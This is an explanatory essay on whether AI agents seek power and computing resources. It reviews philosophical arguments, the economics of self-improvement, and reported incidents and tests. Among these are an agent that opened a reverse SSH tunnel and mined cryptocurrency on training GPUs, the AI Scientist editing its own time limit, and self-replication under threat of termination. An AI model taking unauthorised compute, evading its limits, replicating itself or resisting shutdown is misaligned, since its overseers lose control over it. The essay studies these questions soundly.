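| Retargetability theorem | Many imperfect procedures also favour larger sets of outcomes | Applies only where more computing leads to a larger set |

### Gallow: more choices are not the same as more resources

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes Bostrom's claim that certain things would be useful to have from his claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether a pursuit is rational depends on what it requires giving up, its chance of success and the alternatives. Gallow adds that defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up makes its usefulness trivial, since free birthday candles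 are useful in the same sense.

Some people reply that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligent machine very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the cost low already assumes something about what the agent wants.

Gallow tests the claim about pursuit by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, and drawing her desires at random. If she has n possible acts, an act counts as favoured when the probability that she chooses it is above 1/n. This is a low bar, since with ten possible acts a probability of 11% is enough.

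Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, surviving, improving her own thinking or developing technology. For example, if her only desire were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would delay her.

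The bias against chance comes from averaging. Suppose the planner has three options. Two of them each lead to a single known ending. The third is to start a server that may fail, which leads to one of two other endings with equal probability. If the rewards of all four endings are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the uncertain option is best with probability 7/24, or about 29%, instead of a third. Its expected reward is the average of two draws, which is less likely than a single draw to be very high.

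The bias toward options that leave more choices can conflict with the bias toward options that leave less to chance. Renting computing resources might make many outcomes possible but also make it harder to predict which one will occur. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision.

This is consistent with the theorem on options. In the original server example, Gallow's bias towards more choices also favours renting. He objects to treating more resources and more choices as the same thing. A planner that spends its budget on a server tonight may have fewer choices tomorrow than one that saves the money. Anyone predicting that software will seek computing has to show that, in its environment, more computing opens options at an acceptable cost.

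### Thorstad: what helps a goal and what an agent will do

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) draws a similar distinction, with more emphasis on how much power an agent would pursue. He separates Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help achieve many goals, from Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue those things. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice the others for a gain in one.

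Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe also require many agents to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. The route planner could have a good reason to rent a second server without having any reason to seize a data centre. Neither the theorem on options nor the one on average reward establishes how much power an agent would seek.

Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues' result about avoiding shutdown doesn't prove what the argument needs. It explains why people might fail to stop a machine that was already pursuing power, but not why the machine would pursue so much power in the first place. Drawing on Gallow, Thorstad points out that disempowering people could close options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. This is a problem for anyone who tries to fill the gap by claiming that an agent needs as many resources as possible to keep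 its options open.

Thorstad's Dreamland example is about what counts as an option. Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a single state with no exit. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a renamed copy of everything the agent could do outside. The theorem on options then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

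The same change would reverse the server example. Suppose declining to rent leads to a hundred harmless endings, and the planner idles in all of them but displays a different picture in each. If their rewards are independent draws like the others, the probability that the best ending requires renting is 3/103, or about 3%.

If this conclusion is right, agents can be made harmless by offering them enough trivial choices. A more natural reply is that no sensible goal would distinguish between a hundred pictures. Thorstad sympathises with that reply, but accepting it means giving up the assumption that the counting depends on. If a hundred idle endings can count as one, the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't show that agents will avoid it. The mathematics is sound, but applying it requires knowing which differences between outcomes matter to the agent, and that requires some knowledge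 of its goal.

Thorstad's last objection is to counting relabelled goals. An agent acts on its actual values, so the number of relabellings matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber's values, but that doesn't mean he is only by luck not a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more relabellings that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime.

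Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, so some relabellings may be much more likely than others. Their theorems apply to an arbitrary goal when nothing is known about how it arose. The delivery company knows something about its planner, since it chose the goal, but it may not know which goal the planner has learned.

### Does training resemble a random draw?

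The philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defends the counting approach in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He argues that a random goal represents an observer's ignorance and need not describe how training works. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal has no reason to think the agent values one outcome more than another, or to rule out any pattern of values.

Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and faces a finite sequence of choices and chance events. He shows that, under several definitions of power, having power is useful to such an agent for most goals. He also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. So in many decisions, knowing that power is useful doesn't help predict what the agent will do. He expects it to help more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, unlike a program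 deciding whether to rent one more server.

Tarsney says that an argument from this to a risk must also assume that developers will find it hard to be confident that training has removed the default tendency. He isn't sure that it will be hard. Thorstad thinks training on a broad range of material makes extreme errors in a system's goals less likely. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused on moral grounds, though answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence.

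Goals also differ from rewards. As Turner and Tadepalli note, a reward function changes a system during training but doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue that reward in new situations. The theorems on optimal behaviour count reward functions, so they don't directly describe the goals a trained system ends up with.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered only goals that fit a trained agent's behaviour in training, and argued that an agent with one of those goals would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark points out in *The Veto Variable* (2026) that this result is analytic rather than experimental, and that it assumes the agent has acquired some goal consistent with its training.

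Clark's own argument does not rely on random goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, the possibility that people will stop the work lowers the agent's chance of success, whatever the goal is. An agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected therefore has a reason to make intervention less likely. Clark presents this as a reply to Gallow, but concedes that it shows the direction of the incentive and not its size. The argument concerns human control and does not show that an agent would seek more computing resources.

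A variation on the server example shows how much training could matter even if it left part of the goal open. Suppose the planner never rented a server during training. It learned to value ordinary routes at v, on a scale from 0 to 1, and training did nothing to fix the values of the three endings behind renting. If those values are independent and spread evenly over the same scale, at least one of them exceeds v with probability

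1 − v³.

If v is 0.5, renting is best with a probability of about 88%. If training has taught the planner to value ordinary routes at 0.9, the probability drops to 27%. If the planner judges unfamiliar endings by their resemblance to familiar ones, the three values are not independent and the formula does not apply. To calculate the probability for a real planner, the company would need evidence of how training had shaped the planner's judgements.

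## How rewriting its own code changes what a program needs

When a program rewrites itself to be more efficient, its demand for computing resources can be pushed down or up. Each task takes less compute, so the program can do the same work on fewer machines. But the program also gets more done in each hour of server time, so an hour that wasn't worth its price under the old code may be worth buying under the new. Which effect is larger depends mostly on the program's goal.

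### What a more efficient planner buys

The route planner's efficiency, e, is 1 for its original code. If the planner finds a search method that does two hours' work in one, e rises to 2. C server-hours now do the work that eC hours did with the original code, but they still cost pC, where p is the price of a server-hour. The planner still stops buying hours when another hour would gain less than it costs.

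Take the satiable goal from the earlier example, in which each hour of the original code's work halves the chance of failure. The planner's net gain is now

1 − 2^(−eC) − pC,

and it buys

C = log₂(e ln 2 / p) / e.

At p = 0.001, the original planner buys about 9.4 server-hours and a planner twice as efficient buys 5.2. The second amount is slightly more than half the first because the more efficient planner uses part of the saving to cut its chance of failure from 0.14% to 0.07%.

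For an open-ended goal, let the value of the result grow as (eC)^a, where a lies between 0 and 1. The higher a is, the more slowly returns diminish, and the earlier square-root example is the case a = 0.5. Setting the marginal value equal to the price gives

C = (a/p)^(1/(1−a)) × e^(a/(1−a)),

where e is still the planner's efficiency and not the mathematical constant. At a = 0.5 the exponent on e is 1, so doubling the efficiency doubles the demand, from 250,000 server-hours to 500,000. At a = 0.8 the exponent is 4, and the same rewrite multiplies demand by 16.

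| How the value of the result grows | Hours bought after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|
| Each hour of the old code's work halves the chance of failure | 0.55 times as many |
| As the logarithm of eC | The same number |
| As (eC)^0.2 | 1.19 times as many |
| As (eC)^0.5 | Twice as many |
| As (eC)^0.8 | 16 times as many |

Economists call this kind of increase a rebound effect. It is the reason a more efficient steam engine could raise the demand for coal.

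A rewrite can raise demand even when the goal is satiable. At $1 per server-hour and $1,000 for a successful night, an early version of the planner that is only a thousandth as efficient as the original would gain at most 69 cents from its first hour, so it would buy nothing. A rewrite that makes it four times as efficient raises its demand from zero to about 368 server-hours, because planning is now worth paying for. Further rewrites eventually reduce demand to 9.4 server-hours and below. This all assumes that the planner's goal includes the cloud bill. If it doesn't, no gain in efficiency will reduce the planner's demand.

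Searching for a rewrite also uses compute. The planner with the satiable goal saves about $5 a night by doubling its efficiency from 1 to 2, counting both the smaller bill and the lower risk of failure. If the search takes 100 server-hours, the planner recovers the cost in about three weeks. The square-root planner gains $250,000 a night from the same doubling, so it could spend 250,000 server-hours on the search and recover the cost in one night.

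### Why demand comes in bursts

A program may find useful rewrites at irregular intervals, perhaps one on the second night of trying and no others for a month. Its efficiency changes as soon as the new code starts running. The planner with a = 0.8 would then demand 16 times as many server-hours as the night before, although its goal, its workload and the price of a server had stayed the same.

A rewrite can increase demand even more without making any single hour more productive. Suppose the square-root planner's code can't spread over several machines. In a ten-hour night it can use only 10 of the 250,000 server-hours it would otherwise buy. If it rewrites its code to split the search across machines, its demand jumps to the full 250,000. For the planner with the satiable goal, the same change leaves the total at about 9.4 server-hours but lets it use them all within an hour, on ten servers.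 A rate limit would restrict that burst, but a limit on the night's total wouldn't.

Copying produces the steepest growth. If a program starts one copy of itself every ten minutes, and each copy does the same, there are 64 programs after an hour, 4,096 after two hours and 262,144 after three. Someone who checked once an hour could see a manageable number and then, at the next check, 64 times as many. The doubling continues until something stops it, such as a shortage of machines or a cap like Claude Code's limit of 1,000 agents.

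Bursts also end because of limits within the software. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect "growth spurts" because AI will help with some parts of a process more than others. Suppose the planner spends half its computing time loading maps and half searching for routes. Making the search ten times as fast cuts the total by 45%, but even eliminating the search time would cut it by only 50%. Progress then stalls until the planner finds a better way to load maps. A component can also approach a natural limit. For example, code that already uses a chip at half its capacity can at most double its speed.

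### Returns on reinvestment

Some rewrites make a program better at finding the next one. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) recast this argument as a question of how much further improvement a program gets when it uses its gains in computing power or better algorithms to improve itself again.

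Yudkowsky introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The team pulled out a control rod in small steps, and after each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Once k passed 1, the count kept rising. At k = 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes.

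The same arithmetic applies to rewrites if k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − k), including the first. That total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, so a small increase in k near 1 can greatly lengthen the series that a minor improvement starts. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Real improvements differ in size and k would change over time, so this gives only a rough idea of how sensitive the process could be.

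Yudkowsky describes three cases with very different demands for hardware. If k is well below 1, returns might grow only as the logarithm of the work invested. A thousand units of work would then yield about 6.9 units of improvement, and reinvesting those would add less than 0.01. Faster chips would help so little that manufacturers would have no reason to build new factories. If k is slightly above 1, AI adds to economic growth gradually, and no single program matters much. If k is far above 1, a program might improve quickly by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing access to much more hardware.

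The speed also depends on how long each round takes. In the reactor, the count took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled the count every tenth of a second. Similarly, a program that must wait for a new chip factory improves slowly even if its returns are high, but one that can rent existing servers may complete a round in hours.

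Yudkowsky says the reactor is a simple illustration, not an argument about AI. He also points out that uranium doesn't push a control rod back out, whereas a program seeking the highest return may look for a way around a limit on its resources, including by taking over poorly defended computers.

### What could stop the rewriting

Yampolskiy lists reasons self-improvement might stop. Some would also end the demand for compute, such as when a program already plays checkers perfectly. Others would leave additional hardware as the only way to improve. For many hard problems, programs can find only approximate solutions, and Yampolskiy expects further gains on these to come from more hardware. Planning routes for a large fleet is one such problem, so a planner that had run out of useful rewrites could still benefit from more servers. Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter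 can do, but he considers that limit far away.

A program that rewrites its own code would soon see diminishing returns. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor) that optimises its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second another 3%, and after a few more it would find nothing to improve. These figures are illustrative, but the pattern is plausible because each pass applies the same method to code it has already improved.

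Testing is another obstacle. A rewrite may help with one task and harm another, so the program needs a way to weigh the gain against the loss. A planner that becomes faster on ordinary nights might fail when snow closes half the roads. Yampolskiy adds that small errors are hard to detect while they do no harm. They may accumulate over many versions until the program misjudges its own successors. Thorough testing reduces that risk but uses more compute.

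Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that, in a series of programs where each writes the next, the information in the nth version grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Anyone who has the first program can recreate the millionth by running the series, so the only additional information needed is the number one million, which takes 20 binary digits. The bound doesn't limit speed, and it applies only to a series that takes in no outside information, which excludes programs that learn from traffic data or test results.

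### Would a program build something it can't control?

A program that wants more resources than it can obtain with its present abilities could build a more capable successor to gather them. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) argues that a highly intelligent program would often have a reason not to build one.

In Gans's model, a stronger agent can take everything a weaker agent holds. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips starts with no strength. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on separate AIs with specialised goals, and that it can gain power only by switching on an AI whose goal is power. Once running, this specialist would be stronger than its maker. It would put all its resources into gaining more power and could take the maker's resources too, leaving nothing for paperclips. The paperclip machine can foresee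 this, so it never switches the specialist on. It would still build AIs that do research, because they cannot take anything from it.

Gans's argument is appealingly consistent because it assumes that machines have the same difficulty controlling AI that people do. But it depends on the successor being a separate agent with a different goal, and a planner that speeds up its own search doesn't hand its servers to another agent. Gans concedes that the protection disappears if a program can improve itself while keeping its original goal, and he leaves open whether it can.

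A program may also be better than a person at passing on its goal. People can't write down all their values, but a program with an explicit goal can copy it exactly into its successor. Gans replies that a successor built to gather power might never be sure its job was finished. It would then stay on and keep using resources that its maker wanted. This is a good reason not to build a successor whose goal is power, but it is less convincing against a successor with the maker's own goal, because the two would agree on what the resources were for. The question is harder for systems with learned goals, since further training could change the goal.

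Gans also treats the loss of control as certain. Suppose the paperclip machine can either make 10 paperclips by itself or build a successor that has a 2% chance of staying under its control and would then get enough resources to make 1,000. The successor is worth 20 paperclips on average, so a machine that maximises the expected number would build it. A satiable goal supports Gans's conclusion better, because a planner that already has a 99% chance of success has little to gain from a stronger successor and a lot to lose.

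Even if all of Gans's assumptions hold, his result limits only the taking of resources. He still expects self-regulating AIs to acquire resources through voluntary trade, which includes renting servers. The square-root planner could therefore request 250,000 server-hours without contradicting his argument.

### What self-improving systems have shown

Existing systems provide some evidence of how rewriting affects a program, though their designers usually measured performance rather than demand for computing resources. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Instead of requiring a proof, the coding agent tests its changes on programming tasks.

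The system starts with one agent, made up of a fixed language model and tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system chooses an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the records of its tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

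After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages, it had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification. Its early gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements. The line of versions leading to the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score, and many later improvements built on the 24th agent.

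Some of the changes reduced compute use, and others increased it. Some agents learned to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, which gives the model less text to process. Others made several attempts at each task and used another model to pick the best one, which requires more model calls for every answer. The selection procedure rewarded solved tasks and did not penalize compute use, so an improvement that needed a lot of compute could spread as easily as one that needed little. Zhang and colleagues imposed time and resource limits, and they set the number of rounds, so the agents could not decide to continue. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred what they call "significant API costs", the fees for using language models.

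Later systems can alter more of themselves. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces its modifications, a step towards the reinvestment Yudkowsky had in mind. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task. The compute such an agent needs could therefore change during the task.

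Google's AlphaEvolve provides a rare figure for compute saved. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer supplies instructions, some starting code and a program that scores the results. Language models then propose changes, and the system keeps the best-scoring versions as material for the next round. One result was a rule for Borg, the software that assigns work to Google's machines. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the saving at an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, which would be 7,000 servers in a fleet of a million.

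AlphaEvolve improved Google's scheduler, not its own code. Its task was only to find a better scheduling rule. Google's staff and the systems they had set up still decided what to run on the freed machines.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports rapid improvement in this kind of ability. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

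Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is more informative. Anthropic's staff chose the goal and the checks, and a test doesn't free any machines for other work. Still, the buying rule shows what could happen if a program could speed up its own code this much. With e = 52, the planner with the satiable goal would need about 17 minutes of server time, while the square-root planner would buy 13 million server-hours.

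The best evidence of a rebound in practice comes from OpenAI. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues read this as a sign that AI had become much more valuable in research. The growth is less dramatic than it sounds, because a share can't exceed 100% and so this one must have started at 1% or less. But the growth fits the case in which each hour of compute achieves more and the user therefore buys more hours. The user here was a company, and the figure doesn't show that any model requested the additional compute.

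### Does a shortage of hardware limit the loop?

Researchers disagree about how far AI could improve itself on a fixed stock of machines. Cunningham and colleagues study a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without growth in compute or human labour.

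One estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Doubling the efficiency of training algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Historically, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at about the same rate. Under these assumptions, the self-improvement loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain also doubles effective research effort, or raises it by roughly 15% per point.

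Cunningham and colleagues calculate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that AI had multiplied their output by 4. The company's models gained 16 points over the same period, so output rose by about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the threshold. They think the staff overestimated the benefit, so the true figure may be lower. However, 9% is an average over more than a year in which the benefit was probably rising, so the current figure may be higher. The calculation also relies on uncertain estimates of research spending and algorithmic progress, so it is weak evidence about when the loop might cross the threshold.

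Compute could limit the loop even if the models became excellent researchers, because AI agents might produce ideas faster than the available machines could test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. It is unknown whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of experimental compute, since the one attempt they cite to measure this was inconclusive. Anthropic also lists chip production and the electricity grid as possible constraints.

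In Yudkowsky's fast scenario, a program avoids these constraints for a while by improving its software and gaining access to existing machines. Evidence on how much software can still be improved is mixed. AlphaEvolve recovered only 0.7% from a system that Google's engineers had strong reason to optimise, whereas Mythos Preview found a 52-fold improvement in less optimised code. A program would probably gain most from rewriting the parts of itself that have been optimised least.

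Better algorithms can also increase the demand for hardware when hardware is the limiting factor. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either its compute or its algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. With both at 10, capability is 100. Raising only efficiency to 100 leaves capability unchanged, because compute is now the smaller number. But doubling compute to 20 would then add 300 to capability, compared with 100 under the old algorithms.

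A company with better models earns more revenue and can buy more chips, which lead to still better models. Cunningham and colleagues regard this as already happening within AI companies, although outside investors still fund most of the spending. Anthropic expects that if AI could build its own successors without human help, the supply of compute, or the speed of finding further efficiencies, would determine how fast AI improved. At present, people approve the budgets and sign the contracts for chips, but an agent with a cloud account can already make smaller purchases of compute if its owner lets it.

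## What AI agents have done with computing resources

Meters and access records can show what computing resources an agent used or took, but whether it was seeking more is harder to establish. Good evidence would be an agent that tried to get more compute, used it for its task, and stopped trying once more compute no longer helped with the task. None of the best-known cases shows all three behaviors. In the most widely reported one, an agent in training apparently used its owner's machines to mine cryptocurrency, which uses up compute.

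### ROME and the cryptocurrency miner

ROME is a language model that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained to carry out programming and other computer tasks. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper from the end of December 2025, describes the training. The model receives a task and issues commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain its actions. It reads the output and continues until the attempt ends. The training software then scores the attempt, and the score serves as the reward for reinforcement learning. The program that managed the sandboxes had rules for what each one could reach on the network.

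The first sign of trouble was a burst of security violations from the training servers, which Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported early one morning. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which is doing large amounts of calculation to earn digital currency. The team suspected a misconfigured network rule or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. When the engineers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs, they found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. They also found in the model's logs that it had started the steps that led to the traffic.

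In the two incidents the team singles out, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel (an outgoing connection that lets a computer elsewhere reach back in) from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address, and graphics processors (GPUs) set aside for training were used to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts included no instruction to do either, and the team adds that the tasks required neither. In describing the incidents, the team doesn't identify the tasks, how many GPUs were used for mining, how long they were used, or who would have received the money. It also doesn't quote the model's reasoning.

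Many press reports attributed a motive to the agent. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the agent "apparently decided" that more computing resources and money would help it complete its tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presents the mining as a way to earn a higher reward, though it also says the trigger is unclear. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) links the case to warnings about convergent instrumental goals.

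The team reported no such motive. It called the behaviour "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization", where RL is reinforcement learning. That phrase is hard to interpret, because agents pursue instrumental goals but not side effects.

The explanation that ROME wanted compute for its task also depends on several steps that nobody has documented. Mining turns compute into money, so to end up with more compute, the agent would have to receive the money, find somewhere to spend it, and buy more compute than the mining had used. It would also have to do this before its attempt ended, or have some reason to care about what happened afterwards. The team mentions that the training stage in which agents work on their tasks may last hundreds of seconds, which leaves little time to earn a useful amount of money.

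The scoring may simply have done nothing to discourage mining. The tasks came with software tests, and an attempt that passed them while running a miner in the background could have scored as well as one without a miner. That would explain why training didn't remove the behaviour, but not where it came from. Live Science suggests that ROME's training data may have included material about mining, which is plausible for a model trained on so much code, but it is a guess.

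### Was it the agent, and was it ROME?

Parts of the team's account are also open to doubt. *The curious case of the AI bot that went rogue* (2026), a column in the Australian newspaper The Age, points out that no academic reviewers had checked the paper and that it gives few details of the mining. Neither the team nor Alibaba answered the columnist's questions. They also didn't immediately respond to Axios for its article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

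A commenter on *sfv's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread, proposed that the agent had installed a malicious software package. The tunnel is the main reason to take this seriously, because a connection that lets someone else in would be very useful to an outside attacker looking for machines to mine on, but almost useless to an agent already running inside Alibaba Cloud. The timing evidence also fits this explanation. If the agent ran an ordinary installation command and the package then generated the traffic, the traffic would still coincide with the agent's use of tools, and the logs would still show the agent starting the steps that led to it. A careful team would probably have noticed a hostile package, but the paper doesn't rule one out.

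The paper leaves it unclear whether ROME was the model involved. In a discussion of *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, another LessWrong post, one reader noticed that the incidents appear in the part of the paper on preparing data, before the part on training. The team prepared that data by recording several other language models as they attempted tasks, and one of those models could have caused the incidents. But the team also compared the firewall's alerts with reinforcement learning records and attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which suggests the model was ROME.

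In the same discussion, one commenter describes a post on X by the account FutureLab2025 as a follow-up from Alibaba. According to the quoted post, the model had to investigate unusual processor use on a server as part of a security audit. It went beyond its instructions and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process to investigate. The post also says that everything happened inside a strictly isolated sandbox and affected nothing outside it.

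If that is right, the agent was using the miner to stage a scene, not to get money or compute. But the account's link to the paper's team is unconfirmed, and the two versions conflict. The paper places the behaviour outside the intended sandbox and reports traffic that reached the firewall and real GPUs being diverted from training. It also describes violations in several runs, while the post describes one incident. The paper and the post could be describing different events.

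The team's evidence supports only the conclusion that an agent's commands led to mining on machines the agent was already using. By the team's account, this was misuse of existing compute, which left less for training. Nothing the team published shows an agent trying to get more compute.

According to Axios, the team responded by tightening the model's restrictions and improving its training. The paper describes part of that work, in which the team wrote tasks with hidden security traps, recorded examples of safe behaviour on them, and used the examples in later training.

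### The AI Scientist edits its time limit

An older, less dramatic case is more informative about demand. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released the AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to do machine-learning research. *The AI Scientist* (2024), by Chris Lu and colleagues, describes how the system starts from a small working experiment, proposes an idea, edits the code, runs the new experiments and writes a paper about the results, all for less than $15 per paper. The system ran with very little sandboxing, and Lu and colleagues reported three kinds of trouble with resources.

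In one run, the AI Scientist wrote experiment code that launched itself again. Each new process did the same, so the number of processes grew until a person stepped in. In another run, it changed the code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model it was training, after every step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. Even a small model can fill that much space, since 100,000 checkpoints of ten megabytes each take up one terabyte.

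Both cases look like programming mistakes of a kind people also make, and neither is good evidence that the system was seeking more computing resources. The extra processes started by the relaunching script did no useful work. Frequent checkpoints can be useful in research, but hardly anyone needs one per step, and there is no sign that the system had accounted for the space they would take.

In the third kind of case, experiments ran past the time limit that Lu and colleagues had set, and the AI Scientist sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Unlike in the first two kinds, the system was short of a resource it needed for its task and tried to get more. That fits the definition of wanting more compute, at least for as long as the experiment needed it.

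The system's design makes this unsurprising. If an experiment failed or timed out, the software passed the error back to the language model, which could change the code and try again, up to four times. After a timeout, the model could either make the code do less work or allow more time, which often means changing one number. The task did not penalize longer runs, so the only reason to choose the harder fix was that the developers wanted it, and they had expressed that only through the time limit in the code.

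The AI Scientist needed no lasting goal to do this, just as a coding agent needs none to request a larger machine so that its tests pass. The case gives no reason to think the demand would have kept growing after the experiment finished.

### Tests of whether agents can copy themselves

Accidents are recorded in much less detail than experiments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has run controlled tests of whether an agent can copy itself onto new machines. This ability would matter a great deal for demand because every copy would need somebody's compute.

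*RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black and colleagues at the institute, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources such as money and computers, extracting the agent's own weights from wherever its developer keeps them, getting a copy running on the new machine, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The team tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 families covering these parts. Because the agents were following instructions throughout, a good score shows only that a model can do a task when told to, and doesn't indicate whether it would choose to.

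Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models. It scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine when given only the hardest versions of the tasks. The measure was pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Models could rent servers from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model weights past simple security. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would survive for long. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

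Pass@10 is a generous measure. If each attempt has an independent chance q of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰.

If q is an agent's chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts reaches 50% when q is only about 7%. An agent might have ten attempts if it can retry without anyone noticing, but not if its first failure sets off an alarm.

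In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, and it thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

A high score on separate tasks is compatible with that judgement, because real replication requires every part to work. As a rough illustration, an agent with an independent 60% chance at each of the four parts would complete all of them about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). Moderate progress on each part raises the overall chance quickly, to 66% at 90% per part. Models released during 2026 are much more capable than those tested, so the published scores are best treated as a lower bound.

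Copying is much easier when the agent already has a machine to run the copy on. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Xudong Pan and colleagues told agents built on two openly available models to replicate themselves. The agent based on Meta's Llama 3.1 started a separate working copy in half of the trials, and the one based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so in 90%. Both agents already had access to their own weights and a computer. The trials left out acquiring resources and getting past security, so they covered less of the problem than the title suggests.

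### Tests of whether they would

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) comes closer to measuring demand. Its experiments gave agents realistic jobs running computer systems, such as balancing a changing load, where starting more copies of the agent can be sensible. Some scenarios put the agent under pressure, such as a threat of termination. The researchers measured how often the agents replicated excessively and by how much. More than half of the 21 models showed what the researchers call a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication under pressure.

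This experiment is the one most like the delivery company's route planner with a cloud account. An agent that starts surplus copies might be trying to spread, or it might only be trying to keep a service running. If a shortage of copies would count as failure and the agent isn't charged for extra ones, the safe choice is to start too many, as it is for the planner when the price is zero. An agent can also misjudge the load. Repeating the scenarios with a stated price per copy would help to separate these explanations, since an agent that was only being cautious should start fewer copies as the price rises.

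In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues built a benchmark, InstrumentalEval, to test whether language models adopt instrumental goals that their instructions don't mention, such as avoiding shutdown or replicating. They suspected that models trained by direct reinforcement learning to reason to correct answers would do this more than models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. In early experiments, a model told to make money sometimes pursued self-replication.

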